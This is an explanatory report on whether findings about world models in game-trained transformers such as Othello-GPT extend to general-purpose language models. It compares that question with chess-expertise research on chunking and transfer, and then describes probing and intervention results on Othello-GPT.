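# Do findings about world models in board-game transformers hold for general-purpose language models?

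## What is a world model, and why look for one in a board game?

A language model is a neural network that receives a stretch of text and computes which words are likely to come next. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn to do this from enormous collections of text and code. Researchers disagree about whether they also acquire some internal picture of the things the text describes. One of the most cited pieces of evidence that they do comes from a far smaller network, trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, named this network Othello-GPT and found a record of the board in its internal activity, although the training data contained no board. Because they studied one small network and one game, it takes further argument to extend their finding to large language models.

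### Predicting the next token

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a network design that handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Othello-GPT, a token is the name of a square, such as C4, and there are 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc. In training, the network receives a sequence and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern its computations, so that it would give the actual next token a higher probability. This step repeats over the whole dataset, and no one tells the network what the tokens stand for.

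The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Othello-GPT has eight layers and uses vectors of 512 numbers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from the vectors at earlier positions into the vector at the current one, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network, then processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector rather than replacing it, as Beckmann and Queloz explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), so each position carries a running sum, called the residual stream, that every layer can read from and add to. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

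Attention is therefore the only way information about an earlier move can reach the stream at a later one. A network's weights stay fixed after training, so any information it holds about a changing situation must be in its activations, the numbers it computes for each input.

### Surface statistics or a model of the process

Sceptics hold that a network trained to guess the next word can learn only "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that do not reflect the process that produced the text. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a system that has counted how often "dog" and "cat" follow "The best pet is a", and can continue the sentence without any grasp of pets. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued instead that text is a projection of the world, so a network that predicts text well enough must learn to represent the world. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell,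 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

The dispute matters in practice because correlations that hold in the training data can fail on out-of-distribution input, meaning input unlike that data. Mitchell's example is a network that learned to classify skin lesions as malignant when the photograph showed a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in its training photographs. It did well on similar photographs without learning anything about lesions.

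Good performance alone cannot show that a network has a world model. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, but few people would say that the table models the game. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives this example and concludes that the question is about what happens inside the network.

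### Two meanings of "world model"

The phrase "world model" has an older use in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from rewards. It means a predictive model of how an environment changes over time and in response to an agent's actions, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) traces the idea from a 2018 proposal by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber to Dreamer, MuZero and the Genie series. Dreamer learned how to act entirely inside its learned simulator, MuZero used its simulator to search ahead, and the Genie series generates interactive environments. Engineers build these simulators on purpose and know where they are in the system.

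In the debate about language models the term usually means something weaker, and this is the sense that matters for Othello-GPT: a world model is an internal representation from which one can recover the hidden state of the process behind the data. Nobody puts it there, and it need not simulate anything. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg make this exact. Let W be the world, in this case a game of Othello in progress, and let α be the act of writing down its moves, which gives the network's input X. Cut the network at some layer, so that one part, f₁, turns the input into activations Z and the other, f₂, turns the activations into the output Y. The activations contain a world model M if

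φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

where φ picks the state of interest out of the world (what stands on each square) and g reads the same state off the activations. Both functions must be simple, and for g simple usually means linear. Without that restriction the definition would be empty, since a complicated enough g could do all the work itself. In practice the equation need hold only approximately.

Two further conditions rule out trivial cases. The world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can compute M directly from the input. Whether a square is occupied fails this test because it depends only on whether the square's name has appeared in the list, but the colour of the disc passes because later moves can change it. The world model counts as emergent only if no simple function can compute M from the output, since otherwise the training task would have required the representation.

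A world model in this sense can be quite simple. Mitchell uses a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. It runs from a look-up table, through a map and an orrery (a moving mechanical model of the planets), to a full simulator, which can also predict what would happen if the sun were heavier. A record of the board that changes with every move is roughly an orrery, and finding one is not evidence of a simulator.

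### Reading a property and showing that the network uses it

To learn whether the activations contain the colour of the disc on D4, researchers run the network on many games, save the residual stream after some layer, and label each saved vector with the true colour. They then train a linear probe to predict the label from the vector. For a yes-or-no property, the probe learns a vector w and a number b, and classifies an activation vector x as yes whenever w·x + b is positive. Geometrically, training fits a flat surface to separate the yes cases from the no cases. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), this kind of probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to catalogue the grammatical information in language networks.

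An accurate probe shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but its accuracy may not reflect anything the model learned. Even a network with random weights preserves some information about its input, so a probe on an untrained network is the natural baseline. The problem is worse with more powerful probes. As Mitchell points out in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, if the activations held only a compressed copy of the move list, a sufficiently strong nonlinear probe could decompress the list and compute the board state on its own.

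Even a linear probe may find information that the rest of the network does not use. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might decode the word from the ripples, even though the pond does not use it.

To show that a network uses the information it encodes, researchers have to intervene by changing its activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. In an early example, a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote positive text when researchers held that neuron at one and negative text when they held it at zero. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model causal when its content determines some aspect of the output in this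 way.

Probes and interventions can give opposite results. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image-processing transformer to count black shapes, then copied activations from its run on one image into its run on another. In the last layers, a probe could read the total with over 90% accuracy from the activations for a part of the image containing a shape, yet replacing those activations left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes recovered the total poorly, but copying one shape's activations from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. Similar mismatches occur in networks that process language. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises work from 2021 which found that a probe's accuracy on a property does not track how much the task depends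 on that property. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), interventions on the individual features that a probe relies on suggested that only some of them drive behaviour and that many carry information without affecting it.

A large intervention can produce activations that never occur in normal operation, and the output may then change only because of the disturbance. Millière and Buckner therefore ask for a change that fits the specific hypothesis. After an intervention changes a disc's colour inside the network, the moves that become likely should be those that are legal on the altered board. A failed intervention is also only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a transformer may read and write the same information at several layers, and changing it at one layer may not be enough.

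### Why a board game

Probes need labels, which nobody can supply for most text because nobody can write down the full state of affairs behind a novel or a news report. Othello is a closed game, meaning that it has fixed rules, a finite state, and no chance or hidden information. The list of moves therefore determines the position, and a short program can compute the labels.

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs, and all trapped discs turn over to the mover's colour. A player who has no legal move misses a turn, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

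The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* include a short sample opening. White starts on D4 and E5, Black on D5 and E4. Black plays C4, which traps D4 between C4 and E4, and D4 turns black. White answers C3, which catches the same disc on the diagonal between C3 and E5, and D4 turns white again. The record of the game reads "C4, C3". It never mentions D4, but the colour of D4 decides what may follow: Black can now play D3, trapping D4 against D5, and could not do so if D4 were still black. (Li, Hopkins and colleagues used the mirror image of this starting position, so the opening moves in their data are C5, D6, E3 and F4.)

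Games have other advantages for an experimenter. A computer can generate as many as needed, and Li, Hopkins and colleagues made 20 million Othello games by choosing legal moves at random. There are far too many possible games for a network to memorise. The network can be small enough to train from scratch and inspect layer by layer, and the experimenter knows everything that went into it. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero would not be suitable, because their designers build in the board and the rules. An earlier study had trained a transformer on chess moves and inferred from its predictions that it kept track of the pieces, but had not examined how it stored that information. The Othello researchers did examine this, first with probes and then by intervening on the board representation they had found.

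The Othello-GPT result immediately became part of the wider dispute over whether language models build world models. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, called it "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models" in *Does AI Understand the World*. Mitchell was unimpressed at first because the original probes were nonlinear, but she changed her mind about Othello-GPT when other researchers got linear probes to work. In February 2025 she still found no strong evidence that large models had abstract world models, partly because of signs that Othello-GPT itself relies on many local rules. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* likewise judged it more likely that language models learn bags of heuristics. Beckmann and Queloz, who are more sympathetic, call Othello-GPT a "fruit fly" experiment and warn against extrapolating from a closed system to an open-ended, noisy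 world.

Ng's sentence combines the claim that next-token training can produce a world model with the claim that large language models have them. One network that has a world model is enough to prove the first claim. Othello-GPT is only limited evidence for the second, because it is a single example and rather different from a large language model.

### What could carry over, and what would show it

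The work on game-trained transformers, small networks trained from scratch only on game records, has produced findings of several kinds:

1. A representation of a hidden state can form at all in a network that learns only to predict tokens.
2. The network codes that state in a particular way, for instance along directions in the residual stream that a linear probe can find.
3. The network updates the state as new tokens arrive, and later layers use it to compute the output.
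4. The state, and the output that depends on it, are reliable to some degree, which may drop on out-of-distribution input.
5. A research tool, such as a probe or a method of intervention, gives correct answers about the network.

One of these can extend to large models without the others. Li, Hopkins and colleagues hoped largely that their tools would extend to natural language. A model can also be unreliable even when its performance looks excellent. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan, but its performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets.

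*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that it is still largely unsettled whether conclusions about one family of networks hold for another. The available evidence supports judging each finding separately. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) trained small language models of four sizes from nine random starting points each, and tracked a simple attention unit that looks back to the immediately preceding token. The unit appeared at nearly the same stage of training every time, after roughly two billion tokens, but its position in the network varied considerably more. So even models trained on the same data can be alike in when a mechanism develops but differ in where it is located.

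Direct replication could show that a finding extends to general-purpose language models. Researchers would give a large model text about a changing situation, probe for the state, alter the model's representation of it, and check that the continuation changes to match. Training a bigger transformer on Othello moves would not be enough, because that changes only the size of the network. Li, Hopkins and colleagues suggested an intermediate step, which is to study a language model whose training text happens to include game records. Any such test also needs the check for trivial cases. For example, language models contain linear representations of where places are, but simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of the same facts, so a successful probe may not reveal anything the network derived.

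The other route is to establish what caused the board representation to form, then show that the same conditions hold for large models. This is harder than pointing out that both kinds of model are transformers trained to predict the next token. Kenneth Li, who was first author on the Othello study, noted one large difference in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023). The Othello board captures everything in the move list that affects which moves are legal next, while for a real language model researchers know at best a small fraction of the state behind the text. A story often describes its situation only partly, and its next word depends on grammar and tone as well as on events. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that researchers will find at most a local world model in a general-purpose system, one that applies only to some kinds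 of input.

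## What does research on chess players show about which knowledge carries over?

Psychologists who study expertise faced a similar problem decades earlier, because they did much of their founding work on chess and then had to find out how much of it was true only of chess. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, call chess the "Drosophila" of expertise research, and Beckmann and Queloz make the same fruit fly comparison for Othello-GPT. Chess is complex and purely intellectual, and researchers can measure skill objectively with the Elo rating, which is computed from a player's tournament results. Players rated above 2000 usually count as experts and those below 800 as beginners.

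Research on chess players addresses two easily confused questions. One is whether the knowledge people gain from chess helps them with anything else. The other is whether psychologists' findings about chess players hold for experts in other fields.

### What masters remember

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied why chess masters choose better moves than weaker players. He found no large difference in how many moves the two groups considered or how far ahead they looked. Masters came up with good moves to examine, while weaker players spent much of their time analysing bad ones. The groups also differed clearly in a memory test, in which de Groot showed players a position from a grandmaster game for about five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. Masters and grandmasters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares, and performance fell sharply below master level.

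*Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) found that a master remembered positions better than weaker players only when the pieces stood roughly as they do in games, so the advantage was not simply a better memory. The study tested a master, a strong amateur and a beginner on positions from published games and on positions made by moving the pieces of real ones to random squares. After viewing a real middle-game position of 24 to 26 pieces for five seconds, the master replaced about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. On shuffled positions, skill made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real ones.

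Their master did worse than de Groot's, probably because several of the positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine quieter positions from a book of chess puzzles, the master scored 81%, the amateur 49% and the beginner 33%. The master recognised four of the nine on sight but reproduced them only slightly better than the other five (83% against 79%), so he was not just recalling famous games.

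Chase and Simon explained the result with chunks. They reasoned that because short-term memory holds only about five items, a master who remembers 20 or more pieces must store them in groups of four or five. A chunk is a familiar pattern, such as a common group of pieces around a king, that long-term memory stores as one unit. The player needs to hold only a label for each chunk in short-term memory and uses the label to retrieve the pieces.

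Chase and Simon filmed the same players copying positions that stayed in view, to find where one chunk ended and the next began. When a player placed several pieces after a single glance, the gaps between placements seldom exceeded two seconds. The gaps were longer when the player looked back at the original. Chase and Simon therefore treated a pause of more than two seconds in the memory test as the boundary between two chunks. *Expert Chess Memory*, a later study with different equipment, found closely matching timings, although its masters used much larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study.

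In the full chunking theory, chunks also guide play, because a familiar pattern brings a suitable move to mind. This would explain how de Groot's masters found better moves without searching more than weaker players. Simulations suggested that a master knows around 50,000 chunks, though some critics considered this estimate too high. Players remember mirror images of positions less well than the originals, so chunks seem to be tied to particular squares.

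Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon extended this account in the 1990s with template theory, partly to explain the larger groups. They proposed that chunks a player meets very often grow into templates. A template has a fixed core of pieces and open slots that the player can quickly fill with details from the current position. *Expert Memory* compares chunking and template theory with two rival accounts of chess memory and finds that testing recall of random and distorted positions is among the best ways to distinguish the theories.

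### A finding that held outside chess

Three players are a very small sample, and the result for shuffled positions turned out to be slightly wrong. Gobet and Simon pooled 13 studies and found that stronger players keep a small advantage even on random positions. Chunking theory can explain this, because a few familiar patterns still occur by chance after shuffling, and players who know more patterns will notice more of them. The advantage is harder to explain if masters rely only on a high-level description of the position, or take in the board as a whole, because shuffling destroys the structure that either would depend on.

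By the same reasoning, if experts in other fields also learn by storing small patterns, musicians should remember shuffled notes, and programmers shuffled lines of code, a little better than novices do. Sala and Gobet (2016) tested this across 45 studies in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*. Experts did better than novices in 49 of the 55 experiments. In the 28 samples with enough data to measure the effect, the correlation between expertise and recall of random material was 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Correcting for weak results that researchers may have left unpublished reduced it to 0.29.

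The size of the effect varied by field. The correlation was 0.42 for games, 0.36 for programming and 0.69 for music. It was 0.30 for sports and 0.24 for the remaining fields, but neither figure was statistically significant, with only three samples in each group. The correlation for music may be high because some of the experiments used easier material, with only five notes and nine possible positions for each, so shuffling left more familiar patterns intact. The procedures also differed, since most chess players saw a position for five to 15 seconds and some programmers studied their code for ten minutes. Still, the pooled result fits chunking theory, which had predicted a real but at most moderate advantage.

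Knowledge of chess openings did not help any of these musicians or programmers. Each group had learned patterns from its own material, but they learned in a similar way, so the theory of how people acquire such knowledge held in several fields. In this report, *transfer of a skill* means that what people learn in one field helps them in another, and *generality of a finding* means that a result about experts in one field also holds for experts in others. A researcher can test transfer by giving chess players a task outside chess, and generality by repeating the experiment with experts in another field. A skill can fail to transfer even if the finding generalizes, and the reverse is also possible.

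Much of the classic work compared masters with amateurs, so its findings also need to be checked at other skill levels. PsyPost's *pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* describes a study in which even beginners processed real positions very differently from random ones, which suggests that pattern learning starts early and is not limited to masters.

### How narrow the knowledge is within chess

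Transfer can be poor even between different parts of chess. Experienced players specialise in particular openings, the first moves of a game. *Quantifying human performance in chess* (Chowdhary, Iacopini and Battiston, 2022) found in over 120 million games that experts tend to repeat the same openings while beginners try more of them. *Measuring chess experts' single-use sequence knowledge* estimates from 76,562 games played in 2008 that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves.

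Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, measured how much this specialised knowledge matters. They recruited expert players of similar overall strength who specialised in different openings, and gave them positions to recall and problems to solve from inside and outside their own openings. In their own openings, the players performed about as well as people one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread of scores in a group) above them in general skill. They also examined fewer options, in more depth, than they did with problems from other openings. Even a player's method of search, which might seem to be a general strategy, depended on familiarity with the material.

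Familiar knowledge can also hurt performance. *Inflexibility of experts* used chess problems that had a well-known solution and a better, less familiar one. Experts who saw the well-known solution performed at about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. The strongest players were the least affected, so greater expertise also brought some flexibility.

Chess960, also called Fischer random or Freestyle chess, provides a natural experiment on which chess knowledge carries over. It keeps the usual board, pieces and rules of play but draws the arrangement of the back-row pieces at random from 960 possibilities, which makes memorised openings largely useless. In *The Memory Premium*, Salant, Spenkuch and Almog (2025) studied nearly 150,000 experienced players in their first game of Chess960 on the website Lichess. They looked up which opening moves each player had already played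 in ordinary chess and used a chess program to measure how good every available move was in the new position.

Players preferred moves they already knew. The average move had about a 5% chance of being chosen, and a familiar move was 3.8 to 4.5 percentage points more likely to be chosen than an equally good unfamiliar one. A move at the 95th percentile of quality was only about 3.2 points more likely to be chosen than one at the fifth. The preference for familiar moves was stronger when more pieces stood on their usual squares. It shrank as people played more Chess960, then settled at around 2.5 points after about 25 games.

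This habit was not foolish, because on average players did better with familiar moves than with unfamiliar ones. Familiar moves tended to be worse only when the starting position was very unlike the usual one. A good deal of skill also survives the change of starting position. When the first Freestyle rating list appeared, as TarjeiJS reported in *Magnus Carlsen Hits 2900 As Freestyle Chess Introduces New Ratings*, the player at the top was Magnus Carlsen, who already led the lists for ordinary chess. One champion is thin evidence, but he cannot owe that rating to memorised openings. (A small chess-playing transformer tested in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) dropped from an Elo of 2054 in ordinary chess to 1539 in Chess960.)

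### Does learning chess help with anything else?

Psychologists call it near transfer when learning carries over to a closely related task, and far transfer when it carries over to a distant one. Using skills from ordinary chess in Chess960 is near transfer, while getting better at mathematics through chess would be far transfer.

Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed in 1901 that learning carries over to the extent that two tasks share common elements. Chunking theory predicts less transfer. Sala and Gobet (2017) point out in *Far Transfer* that experts access their knowledge by recognising specific perceptual patterns. Two fields may have the same abstract structure, but if their patterns look different, an expert in one will recognise little in the other.

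Many schools nevertheless teach chess hoping to improve children's thinking, and early results looked promising. *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 24 studies with 2,788 pupils who had chess lessons and 2,433 who did not. The chess groups scored 0.34 standard deviations higher overall, with a larger advantage in mathematics (0.38) than in reading (0.25).

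Nearly all these studies compared chess lessons with ordinary schooling. Children may do better on a test because they are excited by a new activity, or because an enthusiastic instructor expects them to improve. To rule out these explanations, researchers need an active control group, which gets some other new and engaging activity. Only one study in the collection had such a group, and *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that the effect of chess in that study was minimal, at 0.10 standard deviations.

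Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?*, ran two experiments in Italian primary schools that compared chess lessons with lessons in another board game and with normal schooling. In the larger one, 53 pupils had 25 hours of chess lessons, 82 had 25 hours of checkers, and 98 continued with normal school activities. On a six-question mathematics test, the adjusted averages were 1.64 for chess, 1.75 for checkers and 1.83 for normal activities, differences small enough to be due to chance. The second experiment, with 52 pupils, replaced 15 hours of mathematics and science with chess or Go, and chess again brought no advantage over normal lessons. Both studies were small, and in the larger one the researchers did not assign classes at random.

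A trial in English schools was much larger than the earlier studies. Jerrim and colleagues at London's Institute of Education randomly assigned classes of nine- and ten-year-olds either to a year of chess lessons or to their usual timetable. The 1,965 pupils in the chess group had 25 to 30 hours of instruction. One year after the lessons ended, their results in national examinations in mathematics, science and literacy were no different from those of 1,900 pupils in the comparison group. Sala and Gobet note that the trial had no active control group, that the tests may have been too easy to separate the best pupils, and that nobody tested the children immediately after the lessons, so the trial could have missed a short-lived benefit. The lack of an active control group would matter more if the chess group had done better, because the excitement of a new activity could then explain the gain.

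Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, put chess alongside other kinds of mental training in a second-order meta-analysis, which pools the results of existing meta-analyses. They applied stricter rules on which studies to include, and this alone cut the average effect of chess teaching considerably:

| Studies of chess teaching | Number of studies | Average advantage, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
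|---|---|---|---|
| The 2016 meta-analysis | 24 | 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.44 |
| Studies that met the stricter rules | 9 | 0.13 | −0.02 to 0.27 |
| Those with an active control group | 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.25 |

Across all the programmes, which also included music, video games and working-memory exercises, the average far-transfer effect was 0.12, but it fell to zero once the researchers kept only comparisons with active controls and corrected for unpublished results. Near transfer remained after the same adjustments, with working-memory exercises improving performance on other memory tasks by about 0.19 standard deviations. Sala and colleagues conclude that the lack of far transfer is "an invariant of human cognition". That conclusion is too strong for chess, because three studies cannot rule out a modest benefit, though they do show that the large early effects came mostly from weak designs.

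Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, reanalysed Sala and Gobet's later meta-analysis of music lessons and found that some of its comparisons were unfair. In several studies, the control children had practised reading or speech sounds and were then tested on those same abilities, so they needed only near transfer to improve, while the music group needed far transfer. After removing 21 such comparisons, Bigand and Tillmann found a small but significant effect of music lessons (0.23). They did not reanalyse the chess studies, so their criticism does not change the chess results, but it does show that an active control group can make transfer look too small if its activity is close to the final test.

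### Why clever chess players are not evidence of transfer

Chess players score about half a standard deviation above average on tests of mental ability, according to research summarised by Sala and Gobet. Stronger players also tend to score higher than weaker ones. Burgoyne and colleagues combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found an average correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and cognitive ability. This means that about 6% of the variation in chess skill (0.24 squared) is associated with variation in cognitive ability.

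People who are good at reasoning may be more likely to take up chess, improve quickly and keep playing. That would produce the same correlation even if chess taught them nothing outside the game. The results by age and skill fit this explanation better than the idea that chess makes people cleverer. The correlation between chess skill and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was 0.32 in young players but 0.11 in adults, and 0.32 in unranked players but 0.14 in ranked ones. If long practice raised general ability, we might expect the correlation to be strongest among people who had practised longest. This evidence is only suggestive, because ranked players differ less in ability and skill, and a narrow range by itself lowers a correlation. The teaching experiments are better evidence because the researchers decided who learned chess.

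### Backward reasoning in games that are not chess

Economists have tested chess players on backward induction, a skill that seems closer to chess than school mathematics does. It means working out what a rational player would do at the last decision in a game, then reasoning back to the first. The usual test is the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue while the money on offer grows.

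*Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* describes a six-turn version. If the first player stops at once, he gets $4 and his opponent gets $1. If he continues and the second player stops, the second player gets $8 and the first gets $2. If both continue to the end, the first player gets $256 and the second gets $64. But the second player can take $128 by stopping on the last turn, so a player who cares only about money will stop there. The first player can foresee this and should stop one turn earlier. The same argument applies at every turn back to the first, so two players who follow it will end the game immediately, with only $4 and $1.

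In an early experiment on the centipede game, only about 5% of participants stopped on the first turn. *Field centipedes* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2009) found that 69% of highly ranked chess players did, including every grandmaster. Taken alone, this result looks like chess reasoning carrying over to another game.

Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011) found the opposite in *Checkmate*. In the centipede game, their world-class chess players behaved like students and almost never stopped on the first move. They also had the players play Race to 100, in which two people take turns adding a small number to a running total and whoever reaches 100 wins. If the numbers allowed are 1 to 9, a player who leaves the total at 90, 80, 70 and so on can force a win. Many of the chess players worked this out, but even those who reasoned best in Race to 100 were unlikely to stop early in the centipede game.

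The two studies still disagree about how chess players behave in the centipede game, and the difference in stopping rates is too large to dismiss as noise. Race to 100 helps explain why the centipede game is a poor measure of reasoning. In the centipede game, a player can understand the backward argument and still continue, because he expects his opponent to continue too and both then gain. In Race to 100, one player's gain is the other's loss, so players have no reason to cooperate and success depends on looking ahead, which also makes the game more like chess. Chess players may do well at it because of near transfer from chess, or because people who reason well in this way become strong chess players. Neither study can distinguish these explanations, because neither taught chess to a random half of its participants.

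### How far the comparison with networks goes

The distinction between transferring a skill and generalizing a finding also applies to game-trained transformers. Othello-GPT's record of the board is no use for describing a kitchen, just as a chess master's chunks are no use to a violinist. Other networks trained on other data may still form records of their own, but researchers have to examine those networks to find out, as psychologists had to test musicians and programmers.

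The human case also suggests why a finding generalises. Chess masters, musicians and programmers all have a short-term memory that holds only a few items. According to chunking theory, chunks are so useful because of this limit, and since everyone has it, there was good reason to expect the theory to hold outside chess. Transformers do not have the same limit. Attention can reach any earlier move in the input, so a network does not need to compress a position into a few labels. Chunking theory therefore gives no particular reason to expect chess-like chunks inside a transformer, and the limits of human memory cannot explain why a finding about a small network would hold for a large one.

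People and game-trained transformers also differ in what they have learned beforehand. A child in a chess class already has language, some grasp of space and objects, and years of other learning, whereas Othello-GPT started from random weights and was trained only on Othello. Some questions are easier to answer for the network because researchers choose its training data. This removes the problem of self-selection, which affects studies of chess players because clever people may be more likely to take up the game.

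The same difference weakens any prediction from the school experiments. They measured whether 25 hours of chess added something to what children could already do. A game-trained transformer learns only from game records and has no general reasoning ability for chess to improve, so the children's failure to improve theirs does not predict what would happen in the network. It also lacks the everyday knowledge that a chess player can use when the game changes, as in Race to 100. The human results make far transfer from a single game look unlikely, but they do not give a figure that applies to networks.

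The methods of measurement also differ. Chase and Simon had to infer chunks from pauses and from the order in which players put down pieces. They could not change one chunk in a master's memory and see whether he then chose another move. Researchers can intervene on a network in this way, so the evidence about what happens inside one small transformer can be more direct than anything in the chess literature, though that literature covers many more kinds of learner.

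A large model learns from many fields at once and uses the same weights for all of them. Its training text may contain chess games alongside recipes, court rulings and computer programs. No experiment on chess players resembles this. Schooling is perhaps closer, and Sala and colleagues describe its effect on general mental ability as modest but fairly consistent, a better record than that of chess lessons. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory also suggests that breadth should help, since a learner who has studied more subjects is more likely to have met something that shares elements with a new task. A large model could then do well at a wide range of tasks through many small cases of near transfer, without any far transfer. Training on many fields together might instead lead it to develop methods that serve several of them. Studies of human experts cannot settle which of these happens, because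 no person has been trained on so many fields at once with no prior knowledge.

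## What has been found inside transformers trained on games?

Researchers have studied Othello-GPT more than any other game-trained transformer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still calls it the best-known case of a world model in a network trained to predict tokens. It is small. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) puts it at 25.3 million weights, compared with seven billion for LLaMA-2-7B, itself a fairly small language model.

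### Legal moves without memorised games

Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on the 20 million games of random legal moves and another on four-fifths of about 140,000 championship games between human players, keeping the rest for testing. At every step of unseen games, they checked whether the move the network rated most probable was legal. The random-game network chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the championship network 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

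To rule out memorisation, the researchers removed every game that opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves, and trained a new network on 20 million of the remaining games. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, but the network's error rate was only 0.02% on sequences that were not in its training data. Some test positions may have come up in training through a different order of moves, but the network receives only moves, not positions, so it could not have looked them up directly.

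### The first probes and edits

For each of the 64 squares, Li and colleagues trained a probe to classify the square as black, white or empty from the residual stream after a given layer. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes did poorly, misclassifying 20.4% of squares even at the best layer, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Two-layer probes, which are themselves small neural networks, misclassified only 1.7%. Their lowest error rate on the championship network was 9.4%.

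Mitchell's objection that strong probes may compute the board on their own applies here. Two-layer probes on the untrained network were still wrong about 25% of the time, which partly answers the objection. Training therefore made the board much easier to recover from the activations, though the activations may not represent the board itself.

The researchers then changed the activations. They picked a position with board B and an altered board B′ that differed in one square, and moved the activation vector x in small steps towards values from which the probe would read B′:

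x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's reading, L measures how far that reading is from B′, and α sets the size of the step. They edited the vector at the latest move after the fourth layer and again after every later layer. A single edit might not have lasted. In one example, the probe's reading returned to the original colour one layer later.

To score the result, the researchers counted the legal moves on the altered board, took that many of the network's most probable moves, and added the number of illegal moves included to the number of legal moves left out. Each wrong choice therefore counts twice. Over 1,000 test cases, the average was 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. Another 1,000 cases used altered boards that no legal game can reach, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards cannot have appeared in the network's training games,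 so the edit did more than switch it to a familiar position.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in an essentially nonlinear form. This conflicted with the view of some researchers, including Neel Nanda, who expected networks to store each feature as a direction in the residual stream. Nanda distrusted the editing method because it was so elaborate, and spent about 20 hours reanalysing the network for *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*.

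The clue came from neurons that were active on every other move. One seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when Black was to move, and to the opposite colours when White was to move. In both cases, D1 held the opponent's disc and E2 held the current player's. The network predicts moves for both players, who follow the same rules, so it can use the same computations for both if it codes each disc as the current player's ("mine") or the opponent's ("yours").

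The original linear probes failed on this coding because they can only add, and recovering a disc's colour requires multiplication. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is "mine" when c · t = +1. If the network stores c · t along some direction, a black disc gives a positive value on Black's turns and a negative value on White's. To recover the colour, a probe has to multiply the stored value by t, and a two-layer probe can combine the two values in this way. When Nanda trained linear probes on Black's turns alone, or on White's alone, they were almost perfectly accurate, and the two sets of directions were nearly the negatives of each other.

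*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then tested the idea systematically on the random-game network. Wattenberg, who had also worked on the original study, had expected a truly nonlinear code. The table gives each method's accuracy at its best layer.

| Method | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common content of each square at that point in a game, ignoring the network | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
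| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Two-layer probe | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports almost the same linear probe accuracies for separately trained Othello networks, about 75% when pieces are labelled by colour and 99.5% when they are labelled "mine" or "yours".

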